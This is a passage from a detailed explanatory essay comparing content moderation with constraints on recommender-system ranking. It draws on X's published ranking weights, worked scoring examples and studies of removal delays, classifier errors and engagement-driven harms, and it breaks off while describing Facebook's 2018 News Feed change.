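# Constraining recommender systems as an alternative to content moderation

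## How a feed is ranked and where rules can act

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a large pool. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X rely on one to pick, from many millions of posts, the few dozen a person sees on opening the app. Critics blame these systems for spreading hostility, misinformation and material that harms teenagers. The usual remedy is content moderation, in which a human or automated moderator applies rules about content to particular items or accounts. The moderator may remove a post, label it, lower its rank or leave it alone.

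Rules can also act on the software that distributes posts. The ranker is the part of a recommender system that scores candidate items and puts them in order, and its objective is the quantity it is built to maximize. A ranking constraint is a limit on the ranker's data, objective, output or effects. For example, a rule might bar the ranker from using a child's viewing time or from serving one person twenty dieting videos in a row. Unlike a ban on death threats, which is moderation, such a rule does not depend on whether any single video is acceptable. Which constraints are possible depends on how the feed is assembled.

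### One request, step by step

X, formerly Twitter, offers the clearest view of how a feed is ranked because it publishes the code for its "For You" feed. Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, judged that the similarities between platforms far outweigh the differences.

According to the description that X (2026) released with its code in May, a request starts when the user opens the app. The system first loads the user's preferences, the accounts they follow, and the posts they recently liked, replied to or shared. It then gathers candidate posts from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a search across the whole platform. The search represents the user and each post as a list of numbers and retrieves the posts that best match the user.

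Scoring every post for every user would take far too long, so candidate selection is a deliberately rough search that only has to produce a plausible shortlist. Narayanan puts the usual shortlist at a few hundred posts, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of X's August 2026 code, puts X's at a few thousand. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts or with keywords the user has muted.

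For each post that remains, a model estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of a long list of actions, such as liking the post, replying, reposting it, opening the link, following the author, tapping "not interested", blocking the author or reporting the post. X's model makes about sixty such predictions per post. Nearly all of them concern engagement, meaning the actions users take on an item that the platform can record. Narayanan explains that platforms settled on engagement because they can observe it immediately. A company may want revenue, loyal users or even a more civil public debate, but it has no good way to measure what one post at one moment contributed to any of those, so it uses engagement as a proxy.

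The ranker then turns the predictions into one number:

score = Σ weight × predicted probability

The sum runs over all the actions. The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, while the company chooses the weights. Twitter first released its weights in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* called this the first time a major social media platform had published such a formula.

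The formula weights the predicted chance that a viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. In X's August 2026 code, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234, which led to the mistaken claim that one report cancels 468 likes. The report weight is so large because the chance that a particular viewer will report a particular post is normally tiny and would otherwise hardly affect the score.

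X adjusts the weighted sums before setting the final order. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and makes a final pass that balances score against variety. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, fifty posts remain after this pass, a separate system checks them against X's visibility rules, and thirty-five reach the user. The order matters because people stop scrolling. Narayanan cites Instagram's figure that users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016.

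### Three posts and two weights

A hypothetical ranker predicts only likes and comments, and gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. X's August weights for a like and a reply, 0.5 and 5, have the same ratio, and only the ratio affects the order. Three posts are candidates for the top of one user's feed.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 |
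| News explainer | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Hostile political post | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 + 0.80 = 0.88 |

The hostile post ranks first by a wide margin, although it is the post this user is least likely to like. Ten elevenths of its score comes from the predicted comment. Nobody at the company decided to promote hostility, but the formula counts a furious comment the same as a friendly one. If the post came from a stranger, X's multiplier of 0.75 would lower its score to 0.66, still well ahead of the photo.

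The probabilities here are much larger than real ones. Narayanan reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them. The arithmetic is the same for smaller probabilities. With the same predictions, different weights would put the posts in a different order.

### Where moderation acts and where constraints act

A platform that wanted to keep the hostile post from the top of the feed could step in at several points.

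| Stage | What the software does | Rule that can act there |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of posts | Stores what users have uploaded | Moderation: removal of posts or accounts |
| User data | Loads history, follows and settings | Constraint on data |
| Candidate selection | Cuts the pool to a shortlist | Constraint on data or on what is shown |
| Prediction and weighted sum | Gives each post a score | Constraint on the objective; demotion |
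| Reordering | Adjusts scores and picks the final set | Constraint on what is shown; demotion |
| Visibility check | Drops a post or covers it with a warning | Moderation |
| Later requests | Feed the user's reactions back in as data | Constraint on effects |

A rule that limits the data a ranker can use changes the predicted probabilities that go into the ranking formula, but not the formula itself. It might bar implicit signals, which are inferred from behaviour, such as viewing time. The ranker would then rely on explicit signals, which users give on purpose, such as a survey answer or a "not interested" tap.

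A limit on the objective governs which predictions count and by how much, without restricting the data. Companies adjust these settings often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a log of X's releases, the commentator Mick recorded the weight on "not interested" moving from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by December. The weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty measured in likes shrank from about 86 to about 79. A rule that fixed one weight and ignored the others would therefore accomplish very little. The choice of objective can also change the character of a whole feed. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson (2025) observed that people tend to end intense sessions sooner, whether good or bad, and that platforms such as YouTube that maximise viewing time therefore tend to recommend calmer material.

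Limits on what the ranker may show apply either to the finished list or to which posts may enter it. X already imposes one on itself by lowering the scores of repeat posts from the same author. An author's first post in a feed keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. If the author of the hostile post already had two others in this user's feed, the hostile post's score would fall from 0.88 to 0.385, just below the family photo. This requires only counting posts, not analyzing their content.

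Limits on effects are the hardest rules to assign to a stage of a request, because no single stage produces the effect. A user's actions on today's feed become data for tomorrow's, and any change in the user builds up over weeks of exposure, meaning how often and in what order they see a kind of item. A rule of this type specifies a result, for instance that the feed must not make its users more hostile to the other political party, and lets the company decide how to achieve it. Checking compliance requires a holdout, a group of users who stay on a different version of the system for comparison.

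A ranking system's code is not enough to determine how much a change in score affects a post's reach. The code Twitter released in 2023 showed that paying subscribers' posts received a boost in score, but the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that their gain in reach could be less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet. Only Twitter could know the actual gain, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

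### Demotion, the mixed case

Demotion means lowering an item's rank because of a judgement about its content. Mechanically it is ranking, since the post stays on the platform and only a number changes. Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories, marks the political post as hostile, and the platform multiplies its score by 0.4375. The result is 0.385, exactly what the limit on repeat authors gave. (A milder cut, to one half, would leave the post at 0.44 and still in first place.)

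The limit on repeat authors and the demotion of hostile posts use the same arithmetic, but on completely different grounds. To apply the limit, the software only has to count up to three posts by the same author. To apply the demotion, it has to judge correctly whether a post is hostile, and an author who objects is disputing a judgment about their own words, just as they would after a removal. Demotion therefore inherits most of the difficulties of removal, and it makes sense to class it as moderation even though it happens inside the ranker. Narayanan calls it a "soft" form of moderation and notes that platforms increasingly feed scores such as the likelihood of hate speech into their rankers, which blurs the line between moderating and recommending.

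Demotion is also hard to detect and calibrate. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network by resharing. Cutting each user's chance of seeing it by 10% barely changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. This is a toy model, and Narayanan attaches no importance to the exact figures, but it shows why a small adjustment can amount to near-removal. The post's author may never find out, because followers can still come across it and reach varies a great deal anyway. X has tried to address this complaint. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that X's August release included a tool that lets people look up labels on their account or posts that might limit visibility.

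Some labels now change the ranking formula itself. X labels posts that appear to push people to reply, and according to its description of the label, quoted by Mick, predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's rank in the home timeline. If the hostile post carried that label, it would lose its 0.80 for comments, keep 0.08 for likes and drop to last place. Mick could not confirm that the rule was live, because the final switch is missing from the public code. The rule changes the objective, but only for posts that a classifier has singled out, so it belongs with demotion.

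Rules about ranking can also depend on classifying content. A cap on consecutive dieting videos requires software that can recognise a dieting video, and the software will make mistakes. But the cap does not require a finding that any of the videos is bad, and it would allow the twentieth if it were shown a month later.

### Who proposed regulating the ranking

*Regulating Recommending*, by Cobbe and Singh, is an important source of the legal case for regulating ranking instead of posts. They observe that rules on hosting affect what individuals say to one another, even when the rules are addressed to platforms. Much of the speech that worries legislators is lawful, and a society that protects free expression has to tolerate some of it. With problems such as disinformation or violent extremism, they argue, the harm depends on how content is spread as well as on what it says. A conspiracy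 video that would not be a matter for public policy if only a handful of people watched it becomes one when a recommender system finds it a large audience and surrounds it with similar videos that reinforce its message. Both of these are the platform's own actions. Cobbe and Singh accept that their argument does not extend to harms to individuals, such as harassment, abuse or copyright infringement, where the content itself is often the problem.

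Their definition of recommending is deliberately technology-neutral. It covers any algorithmic selection of content based on the platform's own estimate of relevance, interest or popularity, but not a chronological feed of the accounts a user follows. They aim their proposals mainly at what they call open recommending, which draws mostly on user uploads that no editor has reviewed, as on YouTube. They are much less concerned with services like Netflix, which choose their own catalogue.

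Excluding chronological feeds leaves a gap, because constraints on a ranker do not limit posts that spread through resharing alone. Before 2016, according to Narayanan, Twitter ran almost purely on follows and retweets, and posts still went viral because each person who shared a post passed it to a new set of followers. How much this matters depends on how far a platform has moved from follower networks to algorithmic selection. TikTok has moved nearly all the way, and Instagram and Facebook were heading in the same direction when Narayanan wrote.

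In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) approached the subject through design. The group, which included academics and researchers at Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, largely set moderation aside and asked what a system should select once the ineligible items are gone. A ban on false news, they point out, does not determine which true stories a news recommender should put first. Likewise, anyone who says that a ranker should not maximise engagement still has to say what it should maximise, because the software needs some objective to run.

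They acknowledge that asking users what they want does not settle the question. They ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, for a platform to override someone's stated wish to see dieting videos if it can infer that the person has an eating disorder and research indicates that such videos make people with eating disorders worse. Stray has since built a ranker in the open, working with Renée DiResta on MySky for the social network Bluesky. MySky lets people inspect their own feed and change how it works. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduced it in September.

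## What removing posts can and cannot do

A platform that removes posts writes a rule, looks for posts that may break it, has a moderator or classifier decide on each one, and lets the author appeal. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, described how Facebook did this in a November 2018 note that survives in the papers of the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020). At the time, about 30,000 people enforced Facebook's rules and reviewed more than two million items a day. Every step can fail, and more staff or better software would fix only some of the failures.

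### Posts just inside the line

Any rule on content has to draw a line somewhere. Facebook's policy on graphic violence listed 18 kinds of forbidden material, such as images of visible internal organs, and posts that fell short of the line stayed up. According to Zuckerberg, Facebook's research found that the closer a post came to the line, the more people engaged with it on average, even when they said afterwards that they disliked it. The pattern held for suggestive photos that stopped short of nudity and for offensive posts that did not meet the definition of hate speech.

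Zuckerberg argued that moving the line to catch these posts too would leave the incentive in place, because the same pattern seemed to appear wherever Facebook drew the line. Suppose posts run from 1 (bland) to 10 (vicious) and each step up brings 10% more engagement. If the platform bans everything above 8, the 8s get the most engagement. If it then bans everything above 6, the 6s do, and creators still gain engagement with every step towards the limit. The stricter rule removes the 7s and 8s, but only by banning posts that the platform previously accepted.

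Facebook demoted borderline posts instead. It trained classifiers to detect them and distributed them less the more sensational they were. This changes the incentive but requires another judgement about the content of each post. Readers have only the company's word for the rise in engagement and the effect of the demotions, because the note gives no figures for either.

Creators also move towards the line on purpose. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, modelled authors who want to benefit from a harmful trend without losing their posts to a filter. Reduced to a single scale, an author whose post gets through the filter receives

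payoff = z − c(z − x)²

where x is how extreme the author's own view is, z is how extreme the post is, and c is how much the author dislikes distorting that view. An author with x = 0.2 and c = 1 would ideally post at 0.7. If the filter blocks everything above 0.6, the author posts at 0.6, and if the limit drops to 0.5, the author follows it down.

In Ahmadi and colleagues' model, a good filter has a large share of posts close to its boundary. They welcome this, because the filter has pulled the people who wrote them back towards what they originally meant. But if Zuckerberg was right about engagement, a ranker that maximises it would give those posts the biggest audience. The model has been tested only on synthetic data so far. Real users also have cruder methods, such as changing hashtags or disguising key words so that the filter doesn't recognise a post.

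### Harm by repetition

Some harms involve no post that breaks a platform's rules. During the 2023–24 school year, researchers at Meta, which owns Instagram, asked 1,149 teenagers how often Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies, then manually sampled the posts they had seen over three months. Reuters obtained the study, and Deccan Chronicle ran the Reuters story as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. The sample included posts that Instagram's rules allowed but that displayed or judged bodies or touched on disordered eating. These made up 10.5% of what the 223 most dissatisfied teenagers saw, compared with 3.3% for the others.

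The dissatisfied teenagers therefore saw about seven more posts of this kind in every hundred. A removal rule could close that gap only by banning the material for everyone, including people who see it occasionally and come to no harm. The researchers stressed that they could not tell which way the causation ran, since teenagers who already felt bad may have sought the posts out. They also found that Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that might be unsuitable for teenagers. Those tools were built to catch violations, so the figure doesn't measure how well they do that, but it does mean that a platform can't simply use its enforcement software to find this kind of content.

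YouTube has acted on the same concern without removing anything. Google's *Investing to protect teen wellbeing on YouTube* describes certain videos as "innocuous in a single view" but potentially a problem for some teenagers who see them repeatedly. Since late 2023, YouTube has limited how often it recommends these videos to teenagers. YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens* lists six categories of these videos, including those that idealise certain body weights, show intimidation without physical contact, or give bad financial advice. It doesn't report how much repetition fell. Repeated exposure is also part of the European Commission's case against TikTok.

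### Removal after the audience has gone

When a post breaks a rule, the platform still has to find it before most of its audience has seen it. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) studied this timing problem on Facebook, using public posts from 2,551 US news pages collected around the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The researchers recorded each post's likes, comments and shares daily, and treated any post that disappeared as removed. They estimated how much more engagement a removed post would have received from the average growth of surviving posts on the same page, with separate estimates for viral posts.

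In the three weeks before the riot, 3,843 posts were removed, after a median of 21 hours. Within a day, 78% of ordinary posts had received at least four fifths of their lifetime engagement. The removals prevented only 21.2% of the engagement the posts would otherwise have received. Sixty-one viral posts accounted for 45% of all engagement with removed posts, and they stayed up slightly longer than the rest.

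After the riot, Facebook tightened its rules, and on January 12 it began removing older posts. Nearly half of the 2,300 individual posts that disappeared over the next four days were more than 30 hours old. Removing those older posts prevented 0.6% of their predicted engagement.

These estimates have errors in both directions. Daily checks could miss posts that Facebook removed within hours and never picked up posts it blocked before publication, so the data leave out the fastest moderation. But a post could have stayed up for another 24 hours after it was last seen, which makes removal look more effective than it was. The researchers also couldn't see who had deleted a post or how many people had viewed it without reacting.

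A study that checked posts more often found a similar result. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) followed 2.6 million Facebook posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian during the summer of 2023, checking them every two or six hours. Removals prevented 24–30% of predicted engagement. Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025) adds that posts took a median of three hours to collect half of their engagement, and that most of the removed posts were some kind of spam. The estimate may therefore not apply to threats or incitement, which a platform might treat more urgently.

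Edelson attributes the problem to the mismatch between a fast feed and slow moderation. A platform can speed up moderation or slow the feed. Goldstein and colleagues recommended research into slowing the spread of posts, which would give moderators more time to decide.

For illegal material the delays can be much longer. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used the public database in which platforms log moderation decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). For posts that platforms removed as illegal in 2024, they fitted a curve to each platform's delays:

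share still online after t days = e^(−t/τ)

The average delay, τ, was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Even on TikTok's curve, about 85% of the posts were still up after one day.

The team then simulated illegal posts spreading through a network of about 10,000 accounts. Removal prevented at least 95% of the exposure when the average delay was under nine hours, but only about 60% when it was a day. It made no appreciable difference when the average delay was more than 46 days.

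Copyright claims made up 92% of YouTube's records, so the YouTube figure may not hold for other content. For hate speech, its average delay was 12 days. Platforms also class fewer than 1% of their moderation decisions as concerning illegal content, so the database covers a small and possibly unrepresentative selection. The simulated posts spread only between followers, so the simulation omits recommendations to strangers.

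Legal deadlines would not shorten most of these delays. Germany used to require platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours, but such deadlines start only when somebody reports the post. Truong and colleagues note that platforms already report a median response of under 24 hours after a notice, which suggests that most of the delay comes before anyone has noticed the post. Tight deadlines also encourage companies to remove doubtful posts to avoid fines. France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar law over the threat to free expression, and the DSA requires only that platforms act "expeditiously".

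### Wrong decisions

Finding posts sooner means relying on classifiers, and when violations are rare, even a good classifier flags mostly posts that break no rule. Suppose 1,000 posts in every million break a rule, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 950 posts that break the rule and 9,990 that don't. The platform can require more certainty before it acts, but it will then miss more violations. Having a person review every flag brings back the delay.

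Human reviewers also make mistakes. In the note among the Dutch Ministry of Health's papers, Zuckerberg put their error rate at more than one in ten, depending on the type of content. At one in ten, two million reviews a day would produce 200,000 wrong decisions. *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election* describes moderators who have to decide quickly, sometimes without context, and who cannot handle the volume of harmful posts in some communities and regions.

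Facebook's detection software performed unevenly in 2018. It found 96% of the removed nudity before any user reported it, but only 52% of the removed hate speech. For hate speech in Myanmar, the share rose from 13% in late 2017 to 63% within a year, as Facebook invested in software and Burmese speakers. Zuckerberg admitted that the company had been too slow to start there. All these percentages leave out the posts that neither software nor users found. Language models have improved greatly since then and error rates have very likely fallen, but violations are still rare, so even a low error rate can produce many false flags.

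Moderation mistakes affect some groups more than others. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* reports that broad rules on drugs and self-harm can silence people who offer safety advice or support. A post warning about a contaminated drug uses most of the same words as a post selling it. *Relying on the engagement of others*, a review of the choices facing new platforms, also found automated moderation especially poor at handling nuance and context.

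Truong and colleagues cite a Future of Free Speech count of comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden over two weeks in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were legal, depending on the country and platform. This is not an error rate, because legal comments can still break a platform's own rules and some commenters will have deleted their own. Hendrix (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* that by January 2025 Zuckerberg had concluded that Meta's moderation made "too many mistakes". Meta dropped some of its restrictions on speech about immigration and gender.

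### Appeals

An appeal can correct a wrong decision, but usually too late for the post to get most of its engagement. If a platform removes a new post by mistake and restores it two days later, the post has missed the period in which, according to the Northeastern figures, Facebook posts collect 83.5% of their engagement.

Appeals can do more for later posts by changing the rules. The Oversight Board, which reviews contested moderation decisions at Meta, has issued rulings since January 2021. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board credits its recommendations with keeping more speech on Meta's platforms. It has also pressed for better detection. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* records a request that in a crisis the company look for dangerous misinformation itself, without waiting for signals from outside partners. Meta replied in May 2026 that it already does.

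All of this helps people whose posts a platform has removed or who want a particular post removed, but a teenager whose feed has filled up with dieting videos has no decision to appeal.

### Where removal works

Some harms still require removal. A sexual image of a child does harm each time anyone sees it, and a ranker that shows it less often leaves it available. Private messages reach people without a ranker choosing them, so a platform has to act on reports or on accounts. Zuckerberg points out in his note that Facebook could find fake accounts even on encrypted WhatsApp by looking at patterns of activity, without reading messages. A limit that applies only to the feed won't stop a user who searches for instructions on self-harm, whereas removal takes the post out of the feed, search results and direct links at once.

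Banning an account or a whole community also avoids much of the need to remove posts before they spread, because the ban prevents future posts. *X under Musk's leadership* summarises evidence from two platforms. After Twitter banned several prominent users who regularly posted offensive speech, their followers posted less toxic material. Reddit's ban on hate communities reduced hate speech across the site.

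Even slow removal can be worthwhile when posts provoke many others. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, model a harmful post like an infection. Each post directly provokes n further harmful posts on average, and each of those provokes n more. As long as n is below 1, the whole chain contains 1/(1 − n) posts. If the platform removes every post after a fixed delay, each one has time to provoke only m others, and

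harm reduction = 1 − (1 − n)/(1 − m)

Suppose removal comes so late that it prevents only a fifth of the posts that each post would directly provoke. For a mild topic with n = 0.4, m is 0.32 and harm falls by 12%. For a contagious topic with n = 0.9, m is 0.72. The reduction compounds with each generation of posts, so the chain shrinks by 64%, from ten posts to fewer than four.

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to Twitter posts from the second half of 2022. They estimated that removal within 24 hours would have reduced harm by 29% for a typical discussion under #climatescam, 13% for one under #americafirst, and more than half for the most contagious posts. No one actually removed these posts, and the calculation assumes that moderators catch every harmful descendant on the same schedule. Much of what people write under either hashtag is also lawful opinion, so the model is better at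 describing the dynamics of these discussions than at measuring harm.

How quickly a post must be removed depends on the platform. A one-day delay is too long on Twitter but may be tolerable on YouTube. Schneider and Rizoiu cite estimates that a post gets half of its response within 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and nearly nine days on YouTube.

### Moderation steered by feedback

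Platforms can also use removal alongside other measures. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) treats moderation as a feedback system, like a thermostat. The moderator measures the state of the platform, compares it with a target, and adjusts the mix of warnings, demotions, removals and bans.

The simulation followed 10,000 users over 100 time steps, with the effects of each measure based on earlier research. Demoting a post, for instance, cut its contribution to the platform by 75%, while removing it cut the contribution completely and made the author 20% less active. The targets were a much lower average harmfulness and the same user activity and engagement as without moderation. The loss is the sum of the squared deviations from these targets, so lower is better.

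| Strategy | Loss in normal conditions | Loss during a surge of harmful posts |
|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.462 | 1.324 |
| Remove every post above a fixed threshold | 0.645 | 1.263 |
| Match each measure to the severity of the post | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Controller that predicts future effects | 0.080 | 0.908 |
| Controller that corrects current and past deviations | 0.061 | 0.649 |

In normal conditions, fixed removal scored worse than doing nothing. It met the target for harmfulness but reduced activity and engagement, which counted equally in the score. A regulator who cared mainly about harm would score the strategies differently. The two controllers did better largely because they favoured milder measures, and one of them never banned anyone in normal conditions.

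The simulation assumes that the harmfulness of each post is known, so it leaves out most of the difficulty of classification. It also tracks averages for the whole platform, so a controller of this kind would not detect one teenager who sees three times as much dieting material as everyone else.

### Which harms each approach can reach

Legislation has mostly focused on removal. The research group Digital Futures Lab criticises India's 2021 rules for treating platforms as intermediaries when they also curate content. Ranking constraints and removal could each address several harms that the other cannot.

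| Harm | Removing posts or accounts | Constraining the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse images | Necessary, since every copy does harm | Lowers exposure but leaves the image available |
| Threats in private messages | Possible through reports and account bans | No effect, since no ranker selects the messages |
| Harmful posts that a user searches for | Takes them out of the results | Little effect if the limit covers only the feed |
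| Posts that followers pass on by resharing | Works if it is fast enough | Little effect in a chronological feed |
| A dangerous rumour that spreads within hours | Usually too late | Can slow it before anyone has judged it |
| Provocative posts just inside the rules | Only by banning more lawful speech | Can reduce the reward for provocation |
| Many lawful dieting videos in a row | Only by banning them for everyone | Can limit how often one person sees them |

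The two approaches can help each other most with fast-moving rumours. Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms reduce the visibility of a doubtful post while reviewers assess it. A mistake then harms the author less than a wrongful removal, though the harm isn't trivial when half of a post's engagement arrives in three hours. This is still a demotion, and somebody has to identify the doubtful post first. A platform could instead slow every post that is spreading unusually fast, whatever it says, and use the extra hours for review, but this would also slow true and urgent news.

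## What engagement ranking selects for

Limiting a ranker makes sense only if the ranker itself causes harm. The hypothetical ranker with two weights put a hostile post first because it counted a predicted comment ten times as much as a like. If real rankers work that way, they would keep promoting new hostile posts even as the platform removed old ones. But rankers learn from what people do, and some researchers think that people who see a lot of extreme material mostly went looking for it.

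### When longer sessions leave people worse off

Platforms treat what people do as evidence of what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

Their model splits each user into two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to every item, and if it likes the item, the user goes straight on to the next one. A reflective self judges whether the session is still worth the time, but can end it only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. Four quantities determine what happens:

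- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A session has two parts. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W from each item. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going. This part lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Therefore

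expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75, and the platform changes only how moreish its content is.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and beyond 0.8 it stops opening it. Until then, the platform sees only improvement. Sessions are longest at exactly the point where the user gets no benefit, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies.

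A platform could also reach seven items by offering things people want more of. With p = 0 and q raised to 6/7, the average session again lasts seven items, but the benefit is 7 instead of 1. The company can't tell the two cases apart from session length alone, so the problem would remain even if it wanted only to please its users and didn't care about profit.

Engagement isn't always harmful in the model. If the more moreish items are also more valuable, session length and benefit rise together up to a point. The model also leaves out a good deal. Items in it never change the user's tastes, and real platforms record far more than session length. Whether a real feed is closer to chips or to salad is an empirical question, and one way to answer it is to ask its users.

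### What Twitter's ranker picked

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranker, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these roughly twenty tweets in shuffled order and reported what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported whether the author was hostile to the other side.

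The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers varied in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
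| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranker's choices overall, but they liked its political choices less than the tweets they would have seen without it. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For politics, at least, ranking increased time spent but lowered stated preference, as can happen in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

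The team had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, since companies test their rankers partly on whether users come back. Participants did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger and more of the other two emotions the survey covered.

The team also tried ranking by what people said they wanted. They took each person's twenty or so tweets and kept the ten that the person had rated highest. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other side, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

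This side effect may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues used hostility to break ties between equally rated tweets, hostile content fell sharply without the extra tilt towards the reader's own side. They also had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so few civil tweets from opponents may have been available.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users as a whole. Twitter's ranker at the time predicted about ten kinds of engagement, compared with about sixty at X now, so the exact effects are those of an older system. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that X's two feeds differ in their pool of posts as well as their order, because "For You" includes accounts the user doesn't follow. Some of the extra anger may therefore have come from those accounts. But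 the ranker had already influenced whom people followed and what they had learned to post, which would make the chronological feed angrier and the measured gap too small.

### Newer evidence from X and Bluesky

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, avoided the problem of the two pools by looking only at posts from accounts that participants already followed, and asking which of those posts X promoted into "For You". They studied 715 Americans in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the posts for 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and compared the labels with the values participants said they held.

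The study used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation between people's own values and those in posts from accounts they followed averaged 0.30. The correlation between their values and those the ranker promoted was −0.15. This mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a preregistered replication, the figure was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly above zero for Republicans, so the misalignment is well supported only for Democrats.

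Replies may explain it. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs, presumably because people reply to posts they want to argue with. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagements, but Twitter's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like, and X's August 2026 code still weighted it ten times as heavily. A few arguments could therefore bring a user a steady supply of posts to argue with. The evidence for this loop is thin. Only 149 participants contributed labelled engagements, 961 in all, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

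Both audits observed a company's ranker from outside. Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so a team led by William Brady could randomly assign 2,000 politically affiliated users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the experiment. A feed ranked for engagement raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed.

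People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but what they posted, liked or shared did not change significantly. The study covered only Bluesky, whose users lean left, and eight weeks may be too short for habits to shift.

### Facebook's 2018 change

A ranker may change what people post, which comparing two feeds on the same day can't show. The best-known evidence on this comes from Facebook, which rebuilt its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes what happened, based on internal documents.

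Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. He said people would watch less video and spend less time on Facebook, but would interact more with friends and family, which research suggested was better for them. Another motive was that comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

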